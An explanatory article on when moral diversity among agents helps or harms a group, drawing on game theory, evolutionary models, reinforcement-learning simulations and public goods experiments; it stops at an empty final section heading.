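# Moral diversity among agents: when it helps a group and when it harms it

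## What is moral diversity, and how could it help or harm a group?

Moral diversity is variation in moral dispositions among the agents of one population. A moral disposition is a stable tendency to act on certain values or norms. For example, one person might split a windfall evenly with a stranger, another might keep all of it, and a third might spend her own money to see a cheat punished. The agents can be people, animals or computer programs that learn how to behave. Biologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied such populations, and much of their work bears on whether a group whose members differ morally achieves more or less than a group whose members are alike. Researchers call a population heterogeneous (or mixed) if its members have different dispositions, and homogeneous (or uniform) if they share one.

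Dispositions include behaviour as well as opinions. Dean (2012), in *Evolution and Moral Diversity*, describes humanity as a stable mix of psychological types, each inclined toward particular moral attitudes and behaviour. Two people can agree that cheating is wrong but differ in whether they would act to stop it, and that difference also counts as moral diversity. Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2003), in *Differentiating diversities*, use a narrower definition, under which a group is morally diverse when a substantial share of its members (they tentatively suggest 20%) do not value the moral goods that their community values most, such as justice or piety. This makes moral diversity a lack of consensus, and they call it a "fraternal twin of anomie", the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for a breakdown of norms. The broader definition has the advantage of not assuming that moral diversity is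 harmful.

Groups also differ in how diverse they are, and this can be measured in more than one way. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) starts from a definition with three parameters: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly members are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) simulates populations of sixteen agents with nine moral types, with eight agents of one type and one of each other type. These populations have high variety but low balance, so findings about them may not apply to a population split evenly between two types.

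### Values as against skills and information

Moral diversity is variety in what people value, as when two engineers disagree about whether a bridge should exist. It differs from variety in what people know, as with a lawyer and an engineer who both want the bridge built. The best-known arguments for diversity concern this second kind of difference, above all cognitive diversity, which is variety in how people approach a problem. The theorists Lu Hong and Scott Page made cognitive diversity famous with a result on when varied problem solvers beat individually better ones. Applying these arguments to moral diversity without further work would be a mistake.

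There is some evidence that the two sorts of difference have opposite effects. In 1999, Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published a field study of 92 work groups. According to a Scientific American account that Neale co-wrote, differences in education and in role within the firm led to more conflict over ideas, which improved performance. Haidt and colleagues report that, in the same study, differences in values predicted lower effectiveness, efficiency and morale. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999) calls diversity of goals and values potentially the most damaging kind.

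The study is weaker evidence about morality than this suggests. Haidt and colleagues point out that the values were work-related, such as what members took the team's real task or mission to be. The researchers also measured value diversity by asking members how different they thought their goals and values were, and people in a failing team may well come to think that their colleagues want something else. So the safest reading is that teams do badly when their members see themselves as pursuing different goals. Sharing a moral outlook is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a goal.

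Some people hold that diversity is valuable in itself, whatever its effect on the group. Baum and Owe argue that it often is, but only weakly. One of them would use diversity only to break ties between worlds that are equally good in other respects. They find moral diversity an odd case, because if it were valuable in itself, it would be good for people to disagree about what is good. Haidt and colleagues doubt that anyone can coherently want moral diversity, since someone who values tolerance but would prefer a world in which many people do not is treating tolerance as a matter of taste. This dispute is separate from the question of how moral diversity affects a group's results.

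### Two social dilemmas

Most research on that question uses games in which acting morally means giving up some personal gain. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone acts that way.

The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, at the same time and without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Tennant and colleagues used in 2024, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player therefore scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, with 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes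 and Musolesi, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, attributes the pull toward defection to greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector).

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. In a common laboratory version, four players each receive 20 units and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every unit in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, including those who contributed nothing. A contributed unit therefore returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor, who loses 0.6. If everyone keeps everything, each player ends with 20. If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 80 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 units while the other three contribute theirs, that player gets 24 from the pot and ends with 44, while each contributor ends with 24. Such a player is a free rider, an agent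 that benefits from others' contributions without contributing.

Moral dispositions change what a player wants out of these games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares about the sum of both payoffs always cooperates, since cooperation raises the sum from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector. A player who cares only about equality does whatever the other player does, because matching makes the payoffs equal. She therefore cooperates with someone who always cooperates and defects against a selfish player. Conditional cooperators, agents that contribute if they expect others to contribute, behave similarly in the public goods game. This is one reason to suspect that the mix of dispositions in a group matters, in addition to how good each member is individually.

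### What counts as doing better

Groups can do well in some respects and badly in others, so researchers use several outcome measures. Total return is the sum of what all members get. Median return is what the middle-ranked member gets. Equality is usually 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For two players with payoffs a and b, Tennant and colleagues compute it as 1 − |a − b| / (a + b). The worst case is the lowest payoff any member receives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these measures give the following values (with only two players, the median is always half the total, so it adds no information).

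| Outcome | Total return | Equality | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One defects (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection score the same on equality alone, because both outcomes give the players equal returns. Total return doesn't reflect how returns are divided, so it ranks exploitation above mutual defection even though the exploited player would be better off if both defected.

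The fault in total return matters in practice. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) trained populations of thirty agents by reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn from reward by trial and error. Each agent had a social value orientation, an angle that set its target split of reward between itself and others: all for itself at 0°, an even split at 45°, and all for others at 90°. The further the actual split was from this target, the more the agent was penalized. In one game, HarvestPatch, groups of five agents gather apples from patches that regrow unless someone takes the last apple, which kills the patch permanently. Uniform populations of pure altruists (90°) gathered more apples than any other population, but their equality score was 0.29, compared with 0.90 for uniform populations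 of selfish agents. Most of the altruists held back for the sake of the others, while a few took nearly everything. The median return reveals this inequality because a few agents with very high returns cannot raise it.

### Which uniform group to compare with

A mixed group can naturally be compared with either of two uniform groups. Comparing it with a uniform group that has the same average disposition, such as the same average generosity, isolates the effect of variation. Anyone who can choose the members should instead compare it with the best possible uniform group, because they have no reason to hold the average fixed.

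The two comparisons can disagree, as they do for total return in HarvestPatch. At an average of 45°, McKee and colleagues recorded a total return of 764 for mixed populations and 666 for uniform ones, so variation seems to help, although this advantage is uncertain because the standard deviation among the mixed populations was 236, more than twice the gap. Comparing the top scores instead favors uniform altruism. The best uniform populations, the altruists at 90°, reached 1,553, while the best mixed populations, with an average of 75°, reached 1,168. The team ran no uniform population at 75°, so we can't tell how much of the 1,168 came from mixing.

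Many claims about diversity confuse the two comparisons. A mixed group may beat a uniform group of selfish agents only because some of its members are better. In other cases neither comparison is possible. An angle can be averaged, but there is no obvious average of an agent that follows a norm against betraying cooperators and an agent that maximises the total payoff. All nine populations that Tennant and colleagues simulated in 2024 were mixed, so their results can show which majority does better but not whether a mixed population beats a uniform one.

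### One contributor or all of them

Variation among agents can matter even when the average is the same. For example, five agents might each decide independently whether to contribute to a joint task. In a uniform group, each contributes with probability 0.5. A mixed group has two dutiful members who contribute with probability 0.9, one waverer with probability 0.5, and two shirkers with probability 0.1. Both groups average 2.5 contributions, but which is more likely to succeed depends on how many contributors the task needs.

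| Contributors needed | Uniform group succeeds | Mixed group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| At least 2 | 81.3% | 91.8% |
| At least 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| At least 4 | 18.8% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

If one contributor is enough, the uniform group fails only when none of its five members contributes, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The mixed group's probability of failure is only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.4%, because its two dutiful members rarely both fail to contribute. If all five must contribute, the same two numbers become the chances of success, and the mixed group does worse because its two shirkers rarely both contribute.

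The number of contributors varies less in the mixed group. Its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the agents, which is 1.25 for the uniform group and 0.61 for the mixed one. The mixed group has two or three contributors 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the uniform group. Variation among the agents makes the group more predictable, which helps in tasks where the danger is that nobody acts and harms in tasks where success requires an unusually high turnout.

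Five agents who each contribute with probability 0.9 beat the mixed group at both tasks, succeeding 99.999% of the time when one contributor is enough and 59% of the time when all must contribute. However, they make 4.5 contributions on average, most of which are unnecessary when one is enough. These success rates assume that the agents decide independently, so they would not hold if decisions were correlated, as with identical copies of one program.

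The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the two extreme tasks in work published in 1983. In a best-shot public good, the largest single contribution sets the level that everyone enjoys, as when one person saves a building by raising the alarm. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets that level, as when one indiscreet person can give away a shared secret. Cornes (2007) treats these as the ends of a range that also includes "better-shot" and "weaker-link" tasks, in which the strongest or weakest contributions, respectively, count for more than the others but don't alone determine the result.

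Real agents, unlike the five in the example, also adjust to the task. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be lowest in weakest-link tasks and highest in best-shot tasks, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A shirker in a weakest-link task reduces his own benefit along with everyone else's, whereas in a best-shot task each member can hope that another will act. A member who would act regardless of what others do is most valuable in a best-shot task, because that is where self-interested people are most likely to wait.

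The DeepMind experiments fit this picture loosely. In HarvestPatch, one greedy agent can finish off a patch that four others have spared, so the game is closer to the weakest-link end, and the best uniform populations beat the best mixed ones. McKee and colleagues also ran a public goods game called Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. A few willing cleaners can keep the orchard growing for everybody, and the best mixed populations collected 1,939 while the best uniform ones collected 564. But those mixed populations again averaged 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with, so the result may be due as much to that average as to the mixing.

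## Why do moral dispositions differ within one population?

Experimenters chose the members of the populations compared so far, but moral differences also arise without anyone choosing them. People who grow up in the same town under the same laws differ in how much they give, whom they trust and how readily they cheat. Some researchers think that natural selection maintains these differences. If so, a human group may be unable to stay uniform for long, even if uniformity would benefit it. But the mixture isn't necessarily good for the group, because selection depends on how well each type does compared with the others and can maintain a mix that leaves everyone worse off.

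### Dean's argument from a changing social world

Dean starts from the fact that cooperation brings large benefits but exposes cooperators to free riders. A disposition that handles this problem well in one setting may fail in another. Where food is scarce, a person who joins a dangerous hunt with an unreliable companion may die. Where food is plentiful, she can withstand an occasional letdown, and joint ventures are worthwhile. Other people are also harder to adapt to than the physical world. Avoiding foul-smelling water stays a good rule for generations because the water doesn't change in response, but people react to how others treat them, so a successful way of dealing with them may stop working.

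A completely flexible mind could do whatever each situation required, but Dean argues that flexibility has drawbacks. A flexible person has to keep track of what others are like, even though some of them send false signals, and working out a new response takes time and energy. In settings that change little, someone born with the right habits does better than someone who has to discover them. Because some parts of social life are settled and others change quickly, the best amount of flexibility is limited, and evolution may have given different people different amounts of it.

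If minds are only partly flexible and no single psychological type does best in every social setting, several types can persist. Dean proposes that frequency-dependent selection maintains them. This is natural selection in which a type's success depends on how common it is. For example, extraverts may have more success finding mates, but they run more physical risks or put less effort into parenting. As extraverts become more common, introversion gains an advantage, and vice versa. Dean thinks dispositions to cooperate or to be suspicious work the same way. He argues that these psychological types lead people to see the world differently, for instance as more or less dangerous, and that their worldviews then shape their moral attitudes.

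### Evidence from personality and politics

Few researchers had tested that last step when Dean wrote, so he borrowed evidence from political psychology, which studies why people hold their political views. Many of these views concern moral questions, such as equality, punishment and the treatment of outsiders. Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham had found that liberals gave more weight to harm and fairness than to authority, loyalty and purity, while conservatives gave all five similar weight. People who are more open to new experience tend to be liberal, and more conscientious people tend to be conservative, while the other three "Big Five" personality traits show no clear pattern. People who find uncertainty unpleasant, or who think the world is dangerous, also tend to be more conservative.

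Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock's thought experiments support the idea that worldviews connect personality to attitudes. Liberals and conservatives both leaned conservative when they imagined a society that was dangerous or reliably rewarded merit. When the evidence about the society was ambiguous, their attitudes diverged again. Genes appear to play a part too, since genetic differences account for some of the variation among people in both personality and political attitudes.

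This evidence is indirect, as Dean acknowledges. Political psychologists ask different questions from moral psychologists, and he leaves it to future research to show that personality affects moral judgement. An earlier experiment, published in 2007 by Björn Wallace and colleagues, measured something closer to moral behaviour. Swedish twins played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The team attributed more than 40% of the variation in which offers people rejected to genetic differences.

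Even direct evidence of heritability would show only that genes contribute to the differences among people, not why selection has failed to remove them. To establish frequency dependence, researchers would have to show that a moral disposition does better when it is rare. Dean supports this claim with the analogy to extraversion and with models of cooperation, but not with measurements of moral types.

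### A stable mixture that harms the group

The simplest model of frequency dependence is the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on conflicts between animals of the same species. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight until one is injured, and the loser's payoff falls by 4. Doves threaten but retreat from a hawk, and two doves each have an even chance of getting the prize. An animal's average payoff is as follows.

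| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

The −1 is the average of winning 2 and losing 4. If hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk averages −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p, and a dove averages 1 − p. When hawks are very rare, a hawk gets almost 2 and a dove almost 1, so hawks multiply. When nearly everyone is a hawk, a hawk gets almost −1 and a dove almost 0, so doves multiply. The two types do equally well when p is one half, and the population returns to that mix after any disturbance.

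At this stable mix every animal averages 0.5, half of what it would average in a population of only doves. The average payoff is 1 − 2p², where p is the share of hawks, because the prize always goes to someone (1 per animal on average) and the only loss comes when two hawks meet. The average therefore falls as the share of hawks rises. But a population of only doves can't last, because the first hawk to appear gains at the doves' expense. Dean suggests that diverse moral attitudes might help to keep societies stable in a wide range of conditions. That may be true, but the fact that the diversity persists is not evidence for it.

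The harm in this game comes from hawkish behaviour, not from variation among the animals. If every animal were identical and played hawk at random half the time, two hawks would still meet in a quarter of contests, and everyone would still average 0.5. A group can therefore show a stable mix of behaviour even when all its members have the same disposition.

### Honest people, cheats and the cost of telling them apart

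Among people, a cheat's success also depends on whether others can recognise him. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a conscience can be profitable if others can see it. Someone who blushes when she lies will sometimes embarrass herself, but people will trust her where they would not trust a better liar. Cheats would always do better if nobody could tell them from honest people, but if anyone could recognise an honest person at a glance, honest people would deal only with each other and cheats would have nobody to exploit. In Frank's model, telling the two types apart takes some effort, and both survive.

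The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 4 and 0 if only one defects) shows how this works. Suppose that honest agents always cooperate, dishonest agents always defect, and an honest agent can give up 0.6 to check that her partner is honest, which leaves her with 2.4. If she takes a partner at random instead, she gets on average 3 multiplied by the share of honest agents, which is also 2.4 when 80% are honest. Above 80%, honest agents do better without checking, so dishonest agents often meet them and multiply. Below 80%, honest agents check their partners, so dishonest agents are left with each other and get 1, and honest agents multiply.

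The population therefore stays near 80% honest, and honest agents get about 2.4, compared with 3 if everyone were honest and nobody checked. Here too, the mixture is stable but lowers payoffs. The size of the loss depends on how hard it is to detect dishonesty. If checking reduced an agent's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.6, the dishonest share would fall to 10% and honest agents would get 2.7.

*The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (Mealey, 1995) applies this reasoning to sociopaths, who lack guilt, empathy and remorse but have no intellectual impairment. Mealey adopts Frank's view that social emotions are commitment devices. On this view, guilt and affection make people cooperate even when they would gain more in the short term by cheating, and they later benefit from the reputation they earn. Sociopaths can exploit the trust that these emotions make possible. By the estimates Mealey cites, they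 make up 3–4% of men and less than 1% of women. She argues that frequency-dependent selection keeps them rare, because cheating is most successful when few others cheat.

She distinguishes two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths inherit a temperament that makes them almost unresponsive to ordinary socialisation, and she expects every society to contain about the same small share of them. Secondary sociopaths have normal emotions but turn to cheating after a childhood of neglect, inconsistent discipline or social disadvantage, so their numbers should vary with these conditions.

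Mealey also lists five ways in which a stable mix of cheating and cooperation could arise:

- People inherit different strategies.
- Everyone randomises in the same proportions.
- Everyone switches strategy according to the situation.
- Each person's upbringing settles which strategy she will use.
- People inherit different responses to their upbringing.

If everyone randomises or switches in the same way, the population has varied behaviour but no moral diversity. Mealey attributes primary sociopathy to inherited strategies and secondary sociopathy to inherited differences in how people respond to upbringing.

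Her theory is still contested. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called her evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and said she had read too much into the genetic evidence. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), he argued that at least one alternative hypothesis explains her data equally well. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, a 2012 study, points to findings that psychopathy does not reduce reproductive success, but it does not claim to show that psychopathy is an adaptation. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, reviewed the evidence and found possible trade-offs involving fertility, but also described limitations of the frequency-dependent models. A 2026 paper, *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, offers evidence that selection maintains a minority of psychopathic actions, rather than a minority of psychopathic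 people, in a generally cooperative population.

### When a mixture supports cooperation

In the Hawk-Dove game and in Frank's model, the group would do better without its less cooperative members. But suspicious members can help a group if they make it harder for worse ones to get in. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of unconditional cooperators gets the highest possible total payoff, but a single defector can exploit all of them. *Nucleus and Shield* (Lomborg 1996) simulates a population of agents who play many such games. The agents have limited memories and sometimes misunderstand each other, and they change their strategies over time by imitating successful ones and sometimes inventing new ones.

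Cooperation emerged and lasted despite the misunderstandings. It was generally much higher than under tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The stable populations contained a nucleus of cooperative strategies and a protective shield of more cautious ones. A newcomer that could exploit the nucleus would do badly against the shield, so it had trouble outperforming everyone. Universal cooperation would have produced more while it lasted, but the mixture was more durable. This suggests comparing a mixed group with the uniform groups that could survive, as well as with the best uniform group imaginable.

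Dean cites Lomborg's simulation in support of his theory, but it supports only part of the theory. Lomborg's agents could change strategy whenever another one looked better, so his result shows only that a mix of strategies can be stable, not that people with fixed and different dispositions can coexist.

In the models so far, selection produces the variation. John McNamara and colleagues instead asked how selection acts when something else, such as mutation, keeps producing variation. In 2004 they studied a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat for a known maximum number of rounds. If all players are alike, everyone defects in the last round because no later round can reward cooperation. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. McNamara and colleagues found that enough variation in behaviour could prevent this and make high levels of cooperation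 stable. When some partners will cooperate for longer than others, a player can gain by continuing to cooperate and finding out how long its partner will.

A rough calculation with the payoffs above shows that a little variation might be enough to make cooperation worth trying. Suppose that two players meet for ten rounds and that most potential partners always defect, while a few cooperate until their partner defects. An agent who cooperates once to test her partner, then copies the partner's last move, gets 9 against a defector, compared with 10 if she had defected throughout. Against a cooperator she gets 30, compared with 13. The test risks 1 point to gain 17, so it raises her expected score if more than one partner in eighteen is a cooperator. If every partner always defected, the test would always lose her a point.

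In 2008 McNamara and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the choice of partners. Each simulated individual had a level of cooperativeness and a level of choosiness, the minimum cooperativeness it would accept before leaving to find someone else. If everyone is equally cooperative, leaving is pointless, because searching lowers fitness and the next partner will be no better. If cooperativeness varies enough, and individuals live long enough to benefit from a good partner, choosy individuals do better. Uncooperative individuals then lose their partners, so selection favors cooperation. In these two models variation itself helps the group, because it makes testing partners or choosing between them worthwhile.

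### Does selection favor a single degree of morality?

The economists Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, reach a conclusion that seems to leave little room for moral diversity. They consider agents who care partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would get if others acted as they do. For an agent who plays x against a partner who plays y, this can be written as

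(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π is the material payoff and κ is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish. An agent with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow.

The degree of morality that survives depends on assortment, the tendency of similar individuals to meet. For two-player games, Alger and Weibull measure assortment by σ, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. People usually interact with their neighbors and inherit or learn their values from people nearby, so σ is likely to be above zero. Alger and Weibull show that selection favors a degree of morality equal to σ. Pure selfishness is unstable whenever σ is above zero.

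A prisoner's dilemma shows why the two numbers match. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a population of defectors, a rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ and gets 3σ on average. This exceeds the defectors' payoff of 1 if σ is above one third. An agent with a degree of morality κ loses 1 by cooperating, whatever her partner does, and she gives this loss a weight of 1 − κ. If everyone acted as she does, cooperating would bring her 3 instead of 1, and she gives this gain of 2 a weight of κ. So she cooperates if 2κ > 1 − κ, or if κ is above one third. An agent with κ equal to σ therefore cooperates under the same conditions that let cooperators outcompete defectors.

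This result still allows diversity because it rules out only types that behave differently from the favored one. Selection can't separate types that behave alike. If σ is 0.5, agents with κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.9 both cooperate in this game and earn the same payoff. Their values could differ for generations without affecting anyone, until a new situation led them to act differently.

Alger and Weibull also start from a population with one established type and ask whether a rare newcomer could invade it. In the preliminary 2018 paper *A Heterogeneous Evolutionarily Stable Population of Moral and Selfish Individuals*, Ayoubi and Thurm instead ask when two established types can coexist. In their main illustration, completely selfish agents always defect and completely moral agents always cooperate. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing.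 The defector in that last case gets 6 in one version of the game and 4.5 in another. The table gives the results for a population that is half selfish and half moral. Its row for a uniform population applies the same payoffs to agents who all cooperate half of the time.

| | Exploiter gets 6 | Exploiter gets 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment at which both types do equally well | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Average payoff in the mixed population | 2.67 | 2.40 |
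| Average payoff if all cooperate half of the time | 2.75 | 2.38 |
| Average payoff if all always cooperate | 4 | 4 |

In the first version, each agent meets its own type two thirds of the time. A moral agent averages 2/3 × 4 = 2.67, and a selfish one averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 6 = 2.67. If the moral share rises, selfish agents do better, and if it falls, moral agents do better, so the mix returns to this balance. But an agent who cooperates half of the time could disrupt it, because that agent would get 2.75 in this population, more than either established type. Agents with a degree of morality of one third, which Alger and Weibull's result favors here, cooperate half of the time when everyone is like them. So selection could replace a mixture of selfish and moral agents with a uniform population of moderately moral ones, which would slightly benefit the group.

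The second version has the opposite weakness. An agent who cooperated half of the time would earn less than the established types and could not invade. But if the share of moral agents rose slightly above one half, they would earn more than selfish agents and their share would keep rising, and if it fell slightly, they would disappear. Ayoubi and Thurm's definition of stability allows this because it does not require the original shares to return after a disturbance. Coexistence is therefore fragile in both versions as long as assortment is constant. Ayoubi and Thurm note that the outcome over time also depends on how assortment changes as the types become more or less common.

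### Mutation, upbringing and culture

Mutation, rather than selection, may maintain moral diversity. Many genes affect temperament, and new mutations arise in every generation. If each does only slight harm, selection removes them slowly and some variation always remains. On this account, unusual moral types have no niche and do a little worse than average whether they are rare or common. A small, steady share of sociopaths would fit this explanation as well as it fits Mealey's.

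Differences in upbringing could also produce different dispositions from similar genes. Mealey reviews adoption studies in which children faced two risks for later crime: a criminal biological parent and a troubled adoptive home. Children with both risks were far more likely to become criminals than expected from the separate effects of each. If upbringing explains most of the variation, the mix of dispositions could change within a generation, much faster than through selection.

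Culture and reasoning may also explain some moral differences. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the capacity for moral judgement may be a by-product of general intelligence. Even if the capacity evolved because it was useful, people may reach particular moral conclusions by reasoning, much as they do in physics. Two neighbours could then disagree because they have heard different arguments or one has reasoned badly. A single society also contains many families, religions and professions, each with its own norms, so culture can explain some differences within it, although Dean argues that it better explains differences between societies.

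Cross-cultural evidence suggests that people within the same society differ widely. In 2018 Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured altruism, trust and willingness to return favors or punish unfairness, along with attitudes to risk and delay. These preferences varied more within countries than between them, so national culture can't account for most of the variation. Local cultures may account for some of it, and errors in measuring individuals make the differences within countries look larger than they are.

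The most common kinds of evidence, heritability and the share of each type, cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be whether a disposition becomes less successful as it becomes more common, since only frequency dependence predicts this. If upbringing is responsible, a society that wanted fewer cheats could reduce their number permanently by changing how children grow up. If frequency dependence is responsible, removing some cheats makes cheating more successful for the next person who tries it, and the share of cheats will recover unless something else makes cheating less successful, such as a greater willingness to punish it.

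## Can a minority of punishers keep a mixed population cooperating?

Punishment can make cheating unprofitable, but someone has to bear the burden of punishing. Altruistic punishment means punishing a wrongdoer at a personal loss, with no material return. If some members of a population are disposed to do this, even selfish members may cooperate for fear of being punished. How many punishers a population needs, and whether they can survive in it, depend on who the other members are.

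### Fehr and Gächter's experiment

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on altruistic punishment. They had 240 students play the four-player public goods game described earlier. For six rounds the students could only contribute or withhold, and for another six, each student saw what the others had given and could spend up to ten units on punishing each of them. Every unit spent took three from the person punished. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after each round so that no two students met twice. This meant that if punishment led a free rider to contribute more, other students would benefit but the punisher would not.

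Contributions fell from round to round when the students couldn't punish each other and rose when they could. About 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, and 34% did so more than five times. In roughly three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at free riders was the immediate motive. In an earlier experiment, they found that between 53% and 75% of participants gave nothing in the last round when they couldn't punish. When participants could punish and the groups stayed together throughout, 82.5% gave everything in the last round.

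The free rider's incentives explain why punishment worked. Someone who withholds all 20 units gains 12. Each unit spent on punishment takes three units from him, so four units cancel the gain and a fifth leaves him worse off than if he had contributed. If the other three members contribute everything, a free rider punished with five units ends up with 29, when he would have had 32 by contributing. A member who pays for all five units alone drops from 24 to 19.

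The group also loses at first. The punishment destroys 20 units (5 from the punisher and 15 from the free rider), while a free rider who starts contributing adds only 12 per round to the group's total. He has to contribute for two rounds before the group recovers its loss. The group loses much less if the threat of punishment is enough to make him contribute.

### How many punishers are enough?

Most of Fehr and Gächter's students punished at some point, so their experiment doesn't show how few punishers would have been enough. The game's payoffs allow a rough estimate. Suppose a share p of a population always contributes and spends five units on punishing each free rider it meets, while everyone else is selfish. In a random group of four, a free rider meets 3p punishers on average and loses 45p. This exceeds his gain of 12 if p is above 27%. If punishers spend the maximum of ten units, just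 over 13% is enough. A minority can therefore deter everyone else if selfish members know roughly how common punishers are and respond to the average loss.

Applying the same arithmetic to two populations with equal average spending on punishment separates the effect of variation from the effect of more punishment. If 30% of members spend five units on punishing each free rider and the rest spend nothing, the average is 1.5 units per member. If everyone spends 1.5 units instead, a free rider always loses 13.5, which is more than he gains by free riding. In the mixed population he also loses 13.5 on average, but 34% of the time none of the other three members of his group is a punisher and he loses nothing. If he can't tell who the punishers are, the two populations deter him equally well. If he can, he will free ride whenever no punisher is present, and the variation harms the group.

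### Contributors who leave the punishing to others

Punishment seems to solve the original free-rider problem only by creating a second one. A contributor who lets someone else punish ends the round with 24, while the punisher ends with 19. Such a contributor is called a second-order free rider. If people copy whoever does best, second-order free riders will gradually replace the punishers. Once few punishers remain, free riders again earn more than contributors, and contributions collapse.

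Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argued in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that the cost of punishing is a smaller problem than the cost of contributing. In Fehr and Gächter's game, contributing costs a person 12 units compared with free riding, however many others free ride. Punishing costs something only when there is someone to punish. A member who spends 5 units on each free rider pays 15 in a group with three of them, 5 in a group with one and nothing in a group with none. If only one group in twenty contains a free rider, a punisher earns on average a quarter of a unit less than other contributors.

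Even a weak force can offset such a small disadvantage. In the simulations by Boyd and colleagues, this force is competition between groups. People imitate those who do better than themselves, which works against punishers within each group. But groups with fewer free riders are more likely to win conflicts and replace the losers. Earlier models had suggested that altruistic cooperation among unrelated people could last only in small groups, but with punishers it also lasted in large ones.

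### Three types that need each other's absence

Group conflict isn't the only possible answer. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, simulated twenty groups of twenty agents, loosely modelled on bands of hunter-gatherers. There were three types:

- Reciprocators always work, and they expel members whom they catch shirking.
- Cooperators always work but never punish.
- Selfish agents work only as much as the risk of expulsion makes worthwhile.

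A full share of work uses up 0.1 of an agent's fitness and produces 0.2, which the group divides equally. Expelling someone also uses up 0.1. An exile lives alone, losing 0.1 per period, until another group admits him. Agents with higher fitness leave more offspring, who usually inherit their parent's type but occasionally mutate into another. Every simulation began with selfish agents only.

In the long run, reciprocators, who punish shirkers, made up 37.2% of the population, cooperators 24.6% and selfish agents 38.2%. This minority of punishers kept most of the population working, and the average shirking rate was only 11.1%. Since only selfish agents shirk, they must have done so about 29% of the time. Without reciprocators, they would have hardly worked.

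Cooperators always do at least as well as reciprocators in the same group. Bowles and Gintis traced the history of one group to show why cooperators still didn't take over. It formed in period 320 with similar numbers of each type. The reciprocators soon drove out most of the selfish agents, and cooperators took their places. Around period 330, cooperators began to displace the reciprocators as well, and by period 340 the group consisted of many cooperators and a few selfish agents. With hardly anyone left to expel them, the selfish agents shirked more and multiplied at the cooperators' expense. The group then shrank until it disbanded in period 390.

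An isolated group could not have kept this mixture, because the only stable state within a group is one in which everyone is selfish. The mixture lasted in the population as a whole because groups with enough reciprocators prospered and sent out migrants, while groups that had lost theirs declined. The mixed population did far better than the selfish population it started from, but a population of only reciprocators would have done better still, since everyone would have worked and nobody would have had to punish. That population would not have lasted, though. With no shirkers to punish, cooperators earn the same as reciprocators, so they can spread, and their spread allows selfish agents to spread too.

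The result depends on group size and on how much agents move. Reciprocators rarely spread among selfish agents when the average group had more than about 120 members. In the main simulations, offspring began life in their parent's group, so relatives tended to live together. Cooperation survived when Bowles and Gintis instead scattered all offspring at random, but the share of reciprocators fell from about 37% to 22%, and the shirking rate rose from 11% to 24%.

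### What happens when agents can stay out

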